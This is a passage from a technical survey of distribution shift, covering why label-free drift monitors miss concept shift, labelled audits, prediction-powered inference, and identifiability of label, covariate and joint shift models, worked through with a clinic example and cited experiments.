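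Solozobov cites *Conformal Blindness* (2026) as a formal version of the argument, but that note makes a different point, about conformal tests, which use labels. Such a test scores how well each label fits its input and looks for changes in the distribution of the scores. In the note's example, the input and the label are jointly normal numbers whose means move together along the regression line. The label's distribution given the input stays the same, so this is a covariate shift, and the test misses it because the distribution of the scores doesn't change either. Even a monitor with labels can therefore miss a change if it reduces each case to a single score.

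### When the inputs change too

If the inputs and the posterior both change, a monitor can detect the change in the inputs, but this does not determine the harm. The change in accuracy splits into two sums:

target accuracy − source accuracy = Σₓ [q(x) − p(x)] · p(f(x) | x) + Σₓ q(x) · [q(f(x) | x) − p(f(x) | x)]

The sum containing q(x) − p(x) is the effect of the new inputs under the old posterior, which the operator can calculate without target labels. When the flag rate rises from 17% to 38%, this sum is −10.6 points, which is the whole change in accuracy under covariate shift. The other sum is the effect of the new posterior, which the operator cannot estimate from the inputs. If 80% of flagged people are now ill and the risk among the rest has not changed, this second sum is +12.5 points and accuracy is 90.9%. If only 20% of flagged people are ill, it is −10.3 points and accuracy is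 68.1%, but a monitor would give the same alarm in both cases.

### Two experiments with injected shifts

*When to Trust a PFN* tested a label-free monitor called CALD on label shift and concept shift separately. For each batch of target inputs, CALD briefly retrains the model's final layers to contradict the model's original predictions on the batch while still classifying some labelled source cases correctly. CALD raises an alarm if the loss on those source cases is unusually low compared with earlier runs on source batches.

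The experiment covered ten datasets, with two random seeds each. To create label shift, the researchers resampled the test cases towards a skewed mix of classes. To create concept shift, they left the inputs alone and swapped the class labels. They measured detection by the probability that the monitor ranks a shifted batch as more suspicious than an unshifted one, so 0.5 is chance. Five of the datasets show the range of results:

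| Dataset | No shift | Label shift | Concept shift | Accuracy lost under concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 98.2 points |
| Adult Income | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 64.9 points |
| Bank Marketing | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 82.7 points |
| Covertype | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 87.2 points |
| UCI Heart | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 52.2 points |

On nine of the ten datasets, detection under concept shift stayed within 0.03 of its level with no shift. This follows from the invisibility argument, because CALD does not use the target labels and a label swap alone does not change the inputs. The experiment could therefore test only whether the setup kept the inputs unchanged. The setup failed to do so on Covertype, where the researchers had sampled test cases by class. Swapping the labels slightly changed which inputs they drew, and CALD detected the change.

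The label shift results are more informative because the argument can't be used to predict how detectable a label shift will be. Detection scores were between 0.92 and 1.00 on seven datasets, but close to chance on Bank Marketing and a dataset of hospital readmissions. In those two datasets, the classes have such similar inputs that changing their proportions hardly alters the overall mix of inputs. UCI Heart is hard to interpret because a quirk in its source split gave a score of 0.88 even with no shift. Across these injected shifts, an alarm was a poor indicator of lost accuracy, since the label shifts that CALD detected barely changed accuracy, while the concept shifts it missed severely reduced accuracy.

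Solozobov's experiment includes the mixed case. It uses 1.37 million loans made through Lending Club, an American lending platform, between 2008 and 2018. A logistic regression trained on the 2008 loans scored each later year's loans, and four monitors compared each year with 2008. They tracked the distribution of the scores, the distribution of the features, the uncertainty of the predictions and the distribution of the model's confidence. Solozobov ran them on the original data and on three altered versions:

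- random noise added to three features, such as income, growing from 0.3 to 2 standard deviations over the years
- the same noise, with 2% to 20% of the default labels flipped as well
- flipped labels only, from 3% to 25%

Flipping labels changed none of the monitors' readings in any year, with or without the noise. In 2013, for example, the index of feature drift was 1.890 without noise and 1.944 with it, whether or not a fifth of the labels were flipped. Solozobov reports the same pattern in a companion study of 590,540 online payments.

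These equalities would hold on any dataset, because the monitors never receive the labels, and Solozobov rightly calls them a structural verification. In the original data, all four monitors were above their alarm thresholds from 2012 onwards without any injected change, so the combined alarm was already at its maximum and the added noise could not raise it. In 2013 the noise lowered two of the four readings. The share of loans that defaulted rose from 13% in 2009 to 27% in 2017, but the study evaluates the monitors' readings, not the model's accuracy, so it does not show how much harm accompanied the alarms.

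The version with noise alone is also a mixed shift, not a pure covariate shift. As Solozobov acknowledges, adding noise to a borrower's recorded income while keeping the outcome also changes the probability of default given that income. The two noisy versions raise identical alarms even though their labels differ.

### A limit on how far the posterior can move

Assuming a limit on the concept shift is one way to bound accuracy without target labels. Suppose the probability of a positive label changes by at most δ at every input. For a two-class classifier, the probability that each prediction is correct then also changes by at most δ. Accuracy is the average of these probabilities of being correct over the target inputs, so it is within δ of what it would be under covariate shift alone.

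Suppose δ is 5 points in the running example. The risk among flagged people is then between 42.1% and 52.1%, and the risk among the others is between 0 and 7.4%. Accuracy is at least 0.38 × 0.421 + 0.62 × 0.926 = 73.4% and at most 0.38 × 0.521 + 0.62 × 1 = 81.8%. The upper limit is only 3.4 points above 78.4% because a risk of 2.4% cannot fall by 5 points. Under the same assumption, accuracy after a pure concept shift, with the flag rate unchanged at 17%, would be between 84.0% and 91.9%.

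A small δ rules out many plausible changes. Under label shift, the risk among flagged people rises from 47% to 84%, so an operator who wants to allow for an outbreak needs a δ of about 37 points. With that δ, accuracy could be anywhere from 41% to 94%.

Unlabelled data cannot show whether δ is large enough. If the clinic has confirmed diagnoses from past years, it can measure how much a flagged patient's risk of having the disease changed from one year to the next. This gives an idea of the usual pace of change, but a new strain might change the risk faster.

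### Auditing a random sample

An operator who can obtain labels for randomly chosen target cases needs no shift model. The share that the classifier gets right estimates its accuracy, with a standard error of

√(a(1 − a) / n)

where a is the accuracy and n is the number of labels. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error, so a margin of e requires about

n = 1.96² · a(1 − a) / e²

labels. For an accuracy near 80%, this gives:

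| Labels | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | ±7.8 points |
| 250 | 2.5 points | ±5.0 points |
| 700 | 1.5 points | ±3.0 points |
| 6,200 | 0.5 points | ±1.0 point |

These numbers do not depend on how many cases the classifier handles, as long as that number is much larger than n. An operator who doesn't know the accuracy can plan for the worst case, a = 50%, which requires 385 labels for a margin of 5 points. The formula is unreliable when errors are very rare. If an audit of 300 cases finds no errors, the estimated standard error is zero, but the true error rate could still be about 1%.

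The sample has to be random. If the clinic confirms the diagnosis only for flagged people, it learns how many flags are correct but not how many ill people the classifier misses. If 38% of people are flagged and 47% of those are ill, accuracy could be anywhere from 17.9% to 79.9%.

The clinic can still sample flagged people more heavily if it also samples the others and weights the two groups by their true shares, 38% and 62%. If the risks are those under covariate shift, most of the uncertainty comes from flagged people, since nearly everyone else is healthy. Taking two-thirds of the audit from flagged people then cuts the number of labels needed by about half. If the risks are different, the estimate may be less precise but is still unbiased.

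### Labels that arrive late

An audit is quick only if someone can determine the label on demand. A clinic can order a further test, but a lender has to wait to see whether the borrower repays. Solozobov puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. When the labels arrive, they show how accurate the classifier was on those older cases, but they don't help detect a concept shift that has happened since.

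When labels arrive late, a limit on how fast the concept changes also limits the error in an accuracy estimate. Suppose labels take six months and the risk at any input changes by at most one percentage point a month. The operator can estimate the posterior from the newest labelled cases and average it over today's inputs to estimate accuracy. Apart from errors in estimating the posterior, the result is off by at most 6 points, or at most 24 if labels take two years.

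The labels that arrive early are also a biased sample. Suppose 10% of three-year loans default, half of them in the first year, and nobody repays early. After one year, every loan with a known outcome is a default. The lender should therefore evaluate only groups of loans old enough for all their outcomes to be known, or predict something it can observe sooner, such as a missed payment within six months. A missed payment is a different label, though, and its relationship to eventual default can change.

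### Combining a few labels with many predictions

When labels are scarce, predictions for the unlabelled cases can make an audit more precise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, average the predictions over a large unlabelled sample, then correct the average by the errors that the predictions make on a small labelled sample. To estimate accuracy, let Y be 1 if the classifier is right about a case and 0 if it is wrong, and let g(x) be a prediction of Y. With N unlabelled cases and n labelled ones,

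estimate = (1/N) Σⱼ g(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ [Yᵢ − g(xᵢ)]

The 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √(variance of (Y − g) / n + variance of g / N)

With many unlabelled cases, the second term is negligible, so the method is more precise than a plain audit if Y − g varies less than Y does. The correction follows the same idea as the covariate-shift estimator for hospitals that label only some patients, but here the labels come from the target. If both samples come from the same target distribution, the estimate is unbiased however bad the predictions are, with no assumption about the shift.

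Precision depends on how good the predictions are, though. In the running example, suppose g is the source probability that the classifier is right, which is 47% for flagged people and 97.6% for the others. If covariate shift holds, the variance of Y − g is 0.109, against 0.169 for Y, so 65 labels give about the same precision as 100 in a plain audit. If label shift holds instead, these predictions are misleading, and the variance of Y − g is 0.174, against 0.120 for Y. The operator would then need 144 labels to match a plain audit of 100.

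A later version, PPI++, multiplies g by a weight η in both parts of the formula. Setting η to 0 gives the plain audit, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. With many unlabelled cases, the best weight in the example is 1 under covariate shift and about 0.06 under label shift. The operator must estimate this weight from the data, which adds some noise. *No Free Lunch* (2025) calculates the effect of this noise on precision for normally distributed labels and predictions. PPI++ is always less precise than using the labels alone if the two are uncorrelated, and it helps only above a minimum sample size if they are correlated.

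*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* applies the method to a continuous stream. At each step, the monitor receives a few labelled and many unlabelled cases and updates a lower bound on the model's average loss since deployment. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the normal loss by more than a chosen tolerance. The bounds account for repeated checking, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set limit, whatever the shift. The monitor estimates η only from earlier steps, because using the current labels could bias the result.

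One test of the monitor used an image classifier as the pictures became noisier, with 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step and a limit of 25% on false alarms. A larger network supplied the predicted labels. The average loss crossed the tolerated level at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, a monitor that used only the labels did so at about step 800, and a monitor with no labels never did during the test. In a similar test with a language model answering questions, the loss crossed the level at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the one that used only the labels did so at about step 530.

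The predictions therefore reduced the number of true labels needed by only about 40 out of 800 in one test and 30 out of 530 in the other. In both tests, the inputs changed along with the loss. Under a pure concept shift, the predicted losses would keep their old distribution, so the monitor would have to detect the change from the labels alone.

### Measuring concept shift from labelled samples

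An operator who has labels from both populations can try to measure how much of a change is concept shift. The obvious measure is the average difference between the source and target posteriors at the same input. Chen and Xia (2026) point out in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that this difference is undefined at inputs that occur in only one population.

They compare nearby inputs instead. Their method uses optimal transport, which pairs the source distribution with the target distribution so that the average distance between paired inputs is as small as possible. They add a small penalty that spreads the pairs out and makes the solution unique. The resulting minimum, including the penalty, is their measure of covariate shift, S_cov. The average distance between the label distributions at paired inputs is their measure of concept shift, S_con. They prove that

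target error ≤ source error + A · S_cov + B · S_con

where A limits how fast the loss can change as the input changes, and B does the same for the label.

S_con is hard to estimate because each labelled case shows a single label, not the distribution of labels at that input. Chen and Xia therefore average the distance between the labels of paired cases. This works if the input determines the label, but when labels are noisy, paired labels differ even if nothing has changed. Chen and Xia prove that the resulting upward bias is at most √I_source + √I_target, where I is the smallest mean squared error any predictor of the label could achieve in the corresponding population.

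The bias can be large. Suppose the clinic draws two big labelled samples from the source and pairs flagged people with flagged people and the rest with the rest. One person in a pair is ill and the other healthy in 50% of the flagged pairs and 4.7% of the others. The estimated concept shift is 0.124, although the true value is 0. (The bound allows a bias of up to 0.50.)

Subtracting 0.124 as a baseline would not correct the estimate, because the bias changes with the posterior. If every flagged person in one of the samples were ill, the true concept shift would be 0.090, but the estimate would rise only from 0.124 to 0.129. When the risk in one population is close to 50%, a paired label from the other differs about half the time, whatever the risk there. The clinic would do better to compare the share of flagged people who are ill in each sample. This is easy with one yes-or-no input, but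 with many features, few cases have identical inputs.

Chen and Xia expect the bias to be small when the inputs predict the labels well. They tested the method on predicting the heat stability of enzymes, using 60 enzyme families as the source and 120 others as targets. The estimated bounds followed the measured errors closely, and Chen and Xia attribute the poor predictions on new families mainly to concept shift. Some of the estimated concept shift could be noise, however, because any variation in stability that the 20 input features don't explain also makes the labels of paired cases differ.

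## Models in which inputs and labels shift together

A recession or a new strain of a disease can change the inputs, the prevalence and the posterior at once, in which case neither covariate shift nor label shift describes the target. Researchers have proposed wider models that include both, so that an operator would not have to choose between them. A model that allows every label shift and every covariate shift cannot give a single accuracy. In the running example, where the flag rate rises from 17% to 38%, accuracy is 86% under label shift and 78.4% under covariate shift, and such a model allows both targets. A joint model can therefore be identifiable only if it excludes some of these shifts.

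### Factorizable joint shift

He and colleagues proposed factorizable joint shift in 2021. It assumes that the importance weight is a function of the input times a function of the label:

w(x, y) = u(x) · v(y)

Setting v to 1 gives covariate shift, and setting u to 1 gives label shift. A covariate shift followed by a label shift also has this form, because the weights multiply. Suppose a study invites ill people ten times as often as healthy people of the same age, and people over 65 twice as often as younger people with the same health status. The weight for moving from the study to the population is then a factor for age times a factor for health.

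With two classes, the model multiplies everyone's odds of illness by the same factor, k = v(ill) / v(healthy):

q(ill | x) / q(healthy | x) = k · p(ill | x) / p(healthy | x)

In the running example, the source odds of illness are 8 to 9 for flagged people and 2 to 81 for everyone else, so a flag multiplies the odds by 36. This odds ratio is also 36 in the target for every k. Under covariate shift k = 1, and under label shift at this flag rate k = 6.

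Unlabelled data cannot determine k. For any positive function v, the operator can set

u(x) = q(x) / Σᵧ v(y) · p(x, y)

and the resulting target has exactly the observed distribution of inputs. Here are five of the targets that fit a flag rate of 38%:

| k | Prevalence | Risk if flagged | Risk if not flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 5% | 12.5% | 0.4% | 66.5% |
| 1 (covariate shift) | 19.4% | 47.1% | 2.4% | 78.4% |
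| 6 (label shift) | 40% | 84.2% | 12.9% | 86.0% |
| 46 | 70% | 97.6% | 53.1% | 66.2% |
| 471 | 95% | 99.8% | 92.1% | 42.8% |

*Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (Tasche, 2022) proves that with two classes, every target prevalence strictly between 0 and 1 is compatible with factorizable joint shift, whatever the target inputs look like. In the running example, accuracy can be anything from just above 38%, when nearly everyone is ill, to 86.2%, when 37% are. Even if the flag rate stays at 17%, where label shift and covariate shift both imply an accuracy of 89%, factorizable joint shift allows anything from just above 17% to 90%.

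The proof requires that every input can occur in both classes. If 5% of target patients had a finding that only ill people have, for example, the prevalence could not be below 5%. With more than two classes, the formula for u(x) still shows that the data cannot determine v. Tasche does not settle when a given set of class proportions is compatible with the model and determines everything else.

Tasche reports that He and colleagues noted the model is not fully identifiable without target labels. They proposed a way to estimate it, called joint importance aligning, but found that the version without target labels tended to return plain covariate shift. Tasche points out that this version averages v over the source posterior, as if the posterior had not changed. To avoid the covariate-shift solution, He and colleagues divide the inputs into coarse groups, but grouping adds no information about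 k.

### What would make it identifiable

With two classes, k is the only missing number, so one more fact about the labels is enough to determine it. Tasche suggests taking the target prevalence from an outside source such as a central bank or a statistics office. If a survey finds that 40% of the target population is ill, the model gives an accuracy of 86%. Without the model, the same survey shows only that accuracy is between 22% and 98%.

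An operator without such a figure can still bound k by assuming that the shift lies between covariate shift and label shift. Under that assumption, k is between 1 and 6, the prevalence is between 19.4% and 40%, and accuracy is between 78.4% and 86.2%. The model alone does not restrict k to this range.

Another limit applies when one population is selected from the other. Tasche notes that a solution is inadmissible if it implies that someone's chance of selection exceeds 100%. Suppose the target patients are the 30% of the clinic's own patients whom it refers to a specialist. No kind of patient can then be more than 1 / 0.3 ≈ 3.3 times as common in the target as at the source. Label shift would require ill patients to be 4 times as common, so the operator can rule it out. Under the remaining factorizable shifts, the prevalence is between 8.5% and 30.5%, and accuracy is between 69.5% and 84.9%.

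Factorizable joint shift also rules out many realistic changes. With two classes, it cannot describe a concept shift in which the input distribution and the prevalence both stay the same, because the only solution is then no shift. It also cannot describe a disease that becomes more common only among older people, because k has to be the same for everyone. Clayton Scott's model, covariate shift with posterior drift, is more general. It assumes only that the target posterior is an increasing function of the source posterior, so the inputs keep their order of risk. It includes every two-class factorizable joint shift, so at least as many accuracies remain possible under it.

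### Sparse joint shift

Chen and colleagues let the odds change differently in different groups, but only along a few features. In sparse joint shift, the labels and a small set of features can shift together in any way, while the other features keep their distribution given these:

q(other features | shifted features, y) = p(other features | shifted features, y)

The importance weight therefore depends only on the label and the shifted features. Chen and colleagues give the example of a cancer model developed in rich countries and then used in a poorer one, where many more patients are young and the cancer rate among the elderly is higher. If age is the only shifted feature, patients of the same age and cancer status have the same distribution of test results in both places.

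If no features shift, the model reduces to label shift. Otherwise it amounts to a separate label shift within each stratum, meaning each group of people with the same values of the shifted features. When the operator knows which features shift, this suggests an estimator, which Tasche (2023), in *Sparse Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, describes as a conditional version of the confusion-matrix method. For each stratum t and each prediction i,

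q(prediction i | t) = Σⱼ p(prediction i | class j, t) · q(class j | t)

The operator observes how often the classifier makes each prediction in each stratum t of the target, measures the rates p(prediction i | class j, t) at the source, and then solves for the target's class proportions in each stratum.

Suppose the clinic in the running example splits its patients by age. The invented figures below agree with the earlier totals, including the overall sensitivity of 80% and false-alarm rate of 10%:

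| | Younger | Older | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of source patients | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Ill at source | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity at source | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate at source | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Flagged at source | 12.5% | 35% | 17% |
| Share of target patients | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| Flagged in target | 20% | 44% | 38% |
| **Estimated prevalence in target** | 20% | 28% | 26% |
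| **Estimated accuracy in target** | 92% | 72.8% | 77.6% |

Among younger patients, the prevalence is (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 20%, and among older patients it is (0.44 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 28%. Averaging over the new mix of ages gives 26%. An operator who ignored age would again estimate a prevalence of 40% and an accuracy of 86%. Those figures would be wrong because the target has more older patients, who get more false alarms, which raises the overall false-alarm rate from 10% to 23%. An operator who instead assumed covariate shift, with age and the flag as inputs, would estimate a prevalence of 12.5% and an accuracy of 71.0%.

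Splitting the data by age makes the estimates less precise. Only 20 of the 1,000 labelled source patients are both older and ill, so the margin of error for the sensitivity among older patients is about 18 points either way. Their false-alarm rate is also closer to their sensitivity, so a one-point error in their flag rate becomes a two-point error in prevalence, compared with 1.3 points among younger patients.

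Within each stratum, the classifier has to flag the ill and the healthy at different rates. With more than two classes, each stratum's matrix of prediction rates has to be invertible. Using too many strata can violate this condition. If the shifted features contain everything the inputs reveal about the label, the other features have the same distribution in every class within a stratum, and the equations cannot separate the classes.

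### When nobody knows which features shifted

Chen and colleagues take on a harder problem, in which the operator knows only that at most m of the d features shifted. Suppose two explanations fit the target inputs. One uses weights w that depend on a feature set I and the label, the other uses weights w′ that depend on a set J and the label. Subtracting one from the other gives, for every input,

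Σᵧ p(x, y) · [w(x_I, y) − w′(x_J, y)] = 0

When we fix every feature in I or J and let the others vary, each bracket stays constant, as in the argument for label shift. If the functions p(x, y), one for each class, are linearly independent as functions of the remaining features, every bracket is zero and the two explanations are the same. Chen and colleagues require this independence for the true set paired with every rival set of at most m features.

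Only a few features may shift, because two sets of m features can cover all d features once m reaches half of d. No feature is then left to vary, and linear independence fails. If the operator knows which features shifted, there is no other set to consider, and more than half of the features may shift as long as the rest still help to predict the label in every stratum.

### How the estimation works

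Chen and colleagues' method, SEES, searches for weights that depend on the label and a few features and make the reweighted source inputs resemble the target inputs. Applying these weights to the source cases then gives the change in accuracy.

SEES-d handles discrete features and tries every set of m features. For each set, it uses linear regression to fit one weight per combination of label and feature values, so that the reweighted source matches the target as closely as possible in how often the values of small groups of features occur together with each classifier prediction. It keeps the set with the smallest squared mismatch. Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough data, SEES-d finds the true set of shifted features with high probability if exactly m features shifted, the weights are bounded, and the classifier's predictions satisfy a linear-independence condition.

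SEES-c handles continuous features and builds each class's weight from simple functions of single features. It chooses the coefficients that make the target inputs most probable, much as the maximum-likelihood estimator does under label shift. An extra term in the objective is meant to keep the number of shifted features small. SEES-c is faster, but Chen and colleagues do not prove the same guarantee for it.

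Tasche questions the search for the shifted features. If a sparse joint shift holds for some set of features, it also holds for any larger set containing that set, so a better fit does not show that a set is the right one. Covariate shift always fits the target inputs perfectly, and with two classes, so does factorizable joint shift at any prevalence. Tasche also notes that SEES-d scores different sets on different groups of features, so when no small set fits exactly, the scores may not be comparable and the method may miss the best solution.

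### Evidence from COVID-19 tests and census data

In a case study with COVID-19 test records from the Israeli government, Chen and colleagues created a shift in age and label. In the source, 40% of both older and younger people tested positive. In the target, 80% of older people and 50% of younger people did. An older person with a positive test has a weight of 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, while a younger person with a positive test has a weight of 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25. Under label shift, the two would have the same weight. Under covariate shift, people with the same features would have the same weight whatever their test result.

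The true accuracies on source and target differed by 15.5 points. SEES-d estimated a gap of 16.7 points and SEES-c 18.4. The confusion-matrix method, which assumes label shift, gave 26.3, and KLIEP, which assumes covariate shift, gave 1.6.

SEES-d's close estimate may be partly luck. When Chen and colleagues repeated the study 200 times with new samples, the variance of its estimates was 0.0033, a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. That is more than a third of the true gap, although they call the variance small. The standard deviation was 1.7 points for the confusion-matrix method and 0.4 for SEES-c.

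They also compared the methods on the same records under three kinds of shift. Taking the square root of the squared errors they report gives a typical error in percentage points:

| Method | Label shift | Covariate shift in age | Joint shift in age and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEES-c | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| SEES-d | 2.0 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Confusion matrix | 2.0 | 17.9 | 11.6 |
| KLIEP | 6.7 | 2.8 | 13.9 |
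| Classifier telling source from target | 5.4 | 1.0 | 15.8 |

Both versions of SEES had fairly small errors in all three columns, while each of the other methods had a large error in at least one. A simpler method could do better when its own assumption held. Under covariate shift, the weights from a classifier that distinguishes source from target data gave an error of 1.0 point, less than a third of either SEES error. In a separate experiment on pure label shift, SEES did slightly worse than the confusion-matrix method, which Chen and colleagues describe as the tradeoff for covering more kinds of shift.

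SEES-d also needs a value for m. When the labels and three features had shifted, its error was about the same for any m from 2 to 5. Values outside that range increased the error, because too small an m rules out the true shift and too large an m allows several different shifts to fit the data.

Shifts that nobody designed are a harder test than resampled data. Using American census records, Chen and colleagues trained a model on one region or year and estimated its change in accuracy on another. For gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, the root-mean-square errors in percentage points were:

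| Task | SEES-c | SEES-d | Confusion matrix | KLIEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, four regions | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income, four states | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Health insurance, three years | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

Chen and colleagues highlight an error reduction of up to 66%, which is SEES-c's improvement over KLIEP on the insurance task. Its improvement over the confusion-matrix method on that task is 19%. They repeated the comparison with a neural network and a single decision tree, making nine combinations of task and model. SEES-c beat both older methods in all nine. SEES-d lost to the confusion-matrix method in two combinations and to KLIEP in a third. The comparison omits the simplest guess, that accuracy has not changed, so it does not show how much an operator gains by using any of these methods.

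### How much covariate shift the model includes

Chen and colleagues present sparse joint shift as a model that generalises both label shift and sparse covariate shift. Sparse covariate shift is covariate shift driven by only a few features. For instance, if many people move from one city to another and nothing else changes, city is the only shifted feature.

Tasche shows that covariate shift is not in general a special case of sparse joint shift. He proves that, with two classes that can both occur at every input, any set of features that omits some of the inputs' information about the label has some covariate shift that is not a sparse joint shift for that set. Suppose a triage nurse starts to refer patients based on all 20 items in their records. If the nurse uses nothing outside the records, the move from all patients to the referred ones is a covariate shift. But the chance of referral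 depends on all 20 items, so no small set of shifted features can describe the shift. Chen and colleagues' model includes every covariate shift only if all d features may shift, and they acknowledge that the model is then not identifiable.

The sparse form adds the condition that the inputs keep their distribution given the shifted features, which the operator can check without labels. If the data satisfy this condition, and the other features still help to predict the label in every stratum, covariate shift and sparse joint shift on those features either both hold or both fail. Tasche suggests assuming covariate shift in that case because it is easier to handle. In the clinic's data, the flag rate among younger patients rose from 12.5% to 20%, which violates the condition, so at most one of the two models can hold. The accuracy is 71.0% under one and 77.6% under the other.

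### Generalised label shift and exponential tilting

Tachet des Combes and colleagues proposed generalised label shift, which applies the label shift assumption to a summary T(x) of the input instead of the whole input. The distribution of T(x) within each class must stay the same, but everything else may change. For example, a new scanner might change the brightness of images but not the distribution of measured tumour sizes among patients with a given diagnosis.

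If the summary's distributions within the classes are linearly independent, the target class proportions and the accuracy of any classifier that uses only the summary are identifiable. In the running example, the operator who assumed only a constant sensitivity and specificity was applying this model with the flag as the summary. The accuracy of a classifier that also uses image brightness may not be identifiable.

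He et al. use a narrower definition, which also requires the summary to contain all the input's information about the label, in both source and target. Tasche explains that a shift that meets this definition is a factorizable joint shift with v(y) = q(y) / p(y), and the target posterior follows from the class proportions by the same formula as under label shift. An input may become more or less common within the classes, as long as the factor is the same in each. In practice, a suitable summary is hard to find, because without target labels the operator cannot confirm that the summary's distribution within each class has stayed the same.

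Exponential tilting, a model that Maity and colleagues described in 2023, restricts the shape of the weight:

w(x, y) = exp(a_y + b_y · T(x))

Here T(x) is a chosen summary of the input, and a_y and b_y are estimated for each class. a_y is a number, and b_y is a number or a list of numbers, to match T(x). If T(x) is age in years, each class gets a weight that rises or falls exponentially with age. The model reduces to label shift when every b_y is zero, to covariate shift when all classes have the same a_y and b_y, and to factorizable joint shift when they have the same b_y but different values of a_y.

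Tasche notes that every exponential tilt is also a sparse joint shift, with T as the shifted summary. It is therefore identifiable if the rest of the input separates the classes at each value of T. Even when that condition fails, the exponential formula can help if some inputs occur in only one class. At such an input, the ratio q(x) / p(x) equals that class's weight. If T is a single number, two such inputs of the same class with different values of T determine a_y and b_y, and the formula then gives the class's weight everywhere else. The accuracy of these extrapolated weights depends on how well the assumed exponential form holds.

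### Recent variants and a comparison

Two more recent models relax label shift in ways that fit this scheme. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) assumes label shift within each demographic group. This is a sparse joint shift in which the shifted feature, group membership, is known in advance, so the stratified estimator applies directly if both the source and target data include it. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) studies open-set label shift, in which the target also contains a class missing from the source.

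The table lists each model with its identifiability condition. All the models except the open-set model require that every combination of input and label that occurs in the target can also occur in the source.

| Model | What stays the same | When the target is identifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Label given the input | Always |
| Label shift | Inputs within each class | The classes' input distributions are linearly independent |
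| Factorizable joint shift | Odds ratios between inputs | Not in general; with two classes, if the target prevalence is known |
| Covariate shift with posterior drift (two classes) | Order of inputs by risk | Not in general |
| Sparse covariate shift | Label and other features, given the shifted features | Always, if covariate shift is assumed |
| Sparse joint shift, known features | Other features, given the label and the shifted features | The other features separate the classes in every stratum |
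| Sparse joint shift, unknown features | The same, for some set of at most m features | The features outside the true set and any rival set separate the classes |
| Group-conditional label shift | Inputs within each class and group | The inputs separate the classes in every group |
| Generalised label shift | A summary of the input, within each class | Class proportions: the summary separates the classes; full posterior: the summary must also contain all information about the label |
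| Exponential tilting | The input given the label and the chosen summary | The rest of the input separates the classes at each value of the summary, or each class has enough inputs of its own |
| Open-set label shift | Inputs within each familiar class | Only with a further assumption about the new class's inputs |

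## Deciding which shift model holds

When the flag rate in the running example rises from 17% to 38%, accuracy is 86% under label shift and 78.4% under covariate shift. An operator without target labels can choose between the models by asking whether the label causes the inputs or the inputs cause the label, and can check whether the target inputs are possible under each model. If the choice is still unclear, a few target labels may settle it.

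### The causal argument

Lipton and colleagues credit Schölkopf and colleagues (2012) with linking covariate shift to tasks that predict an effect from its cause, and label shift to tasks that predict a cause from its effect. Tasche cites a 2005 paper by Fawcett and Flach for the same kind of choice. The argument has three premises:

1. Either the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs, and nothing unrecorded influences both.
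2. The process that turns causes into effects does not depend on how common each cause is.
3. Between source and target, only the distribution of the cause has changed.

If the inputs cause the label, the process in the second premise is p(y | x). It stays the same while the distribution of inputs changes, which is covariate shift. If the label causes the inputs, as when a disease causes symptoms, the process is p(x | y). It stays the same while the prevalence changes, which is label shift.

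The second premise also suggests that the rival model, covariate shift, would hold only by coincidence. Suppose the disease causes the findings that trigger a flag, and the disease becomes more common. For covariate shift to hold at a flag rate of 38%, the sensitivity would have to rise from 80% to 92% and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 25%, so that 47% of flagged people and 2.4% of the others were still ill. Nothing about an outbreak would make both rates rise by those amounts.

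This premise has a testable consequence. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, explain that if the inputs cause the label, the distribution of the inputs carries no information about p(y | x), so in theory extra unlabelled inputs should not help in learning it. If the label causes the inputs, extra unlabelled inputs may help. They expect real tasks to follow this pattern but call for more experiments.

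### Hard cases

A diagnosis often draws on both causes and effects of the disease, so the first premise fails. Suppose half of the source population smokes, and 16% of smokers and 4% of non-smokers have a lung infection. The classifier uses smoking and symptoms, and the symptoms depend only on whether a person is infected. If more people smoke in the target population and nothing else changes, this is covariate shift, because the importance weight depends only on smoking, which is an input.

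If an outbreak instead quadruples everyone's risk, to 64% and 16%, neither model holds. Covariate shift fails because the posterior has risen, and label shift fails because the share of smokers among healthy people has fallen from 47% to 30%. Label shift does hold among smokers and among non-smokers separately, so the clinic can use the stratified estimator described under sparse joint shift. Label shift also holds for the symptoms alone, both in the outbreak and when more people smoke. The clinic can therefore estimate the prevalence with a second classifier that ignores smoking, even if the deployed classifier uses it.

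How cases are selected can override the causal direction in determining which shift model holds. Castro and colleagues distinguish selection based on the image, on the label, and on both. Selection on the image alone leaves p(y | x) unchanged, and selection on the label alone leaves p(x | y) unchanged, whether x causes y or y causes x. For example, having an infected housemate causes infection, but a study that recruits equal numbers of infected and uninfected people differs from the population by a label shift.

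The way data are selected can produce covariate shift even when the label causes the features. Skin cancer causes a lesion's appearance, but dermatologists send only suspicious-looking lesions for biopsy. If they judge by the image alone, the move from biopsied lesions to all lesions is a covariate shift, although the source data lack lesions that never look suspicious. If they also consider the patient's history, which the classifier does not see, selection can depend on the diagnosis even among identical images, and neither covariate shift nor label shift need hold.

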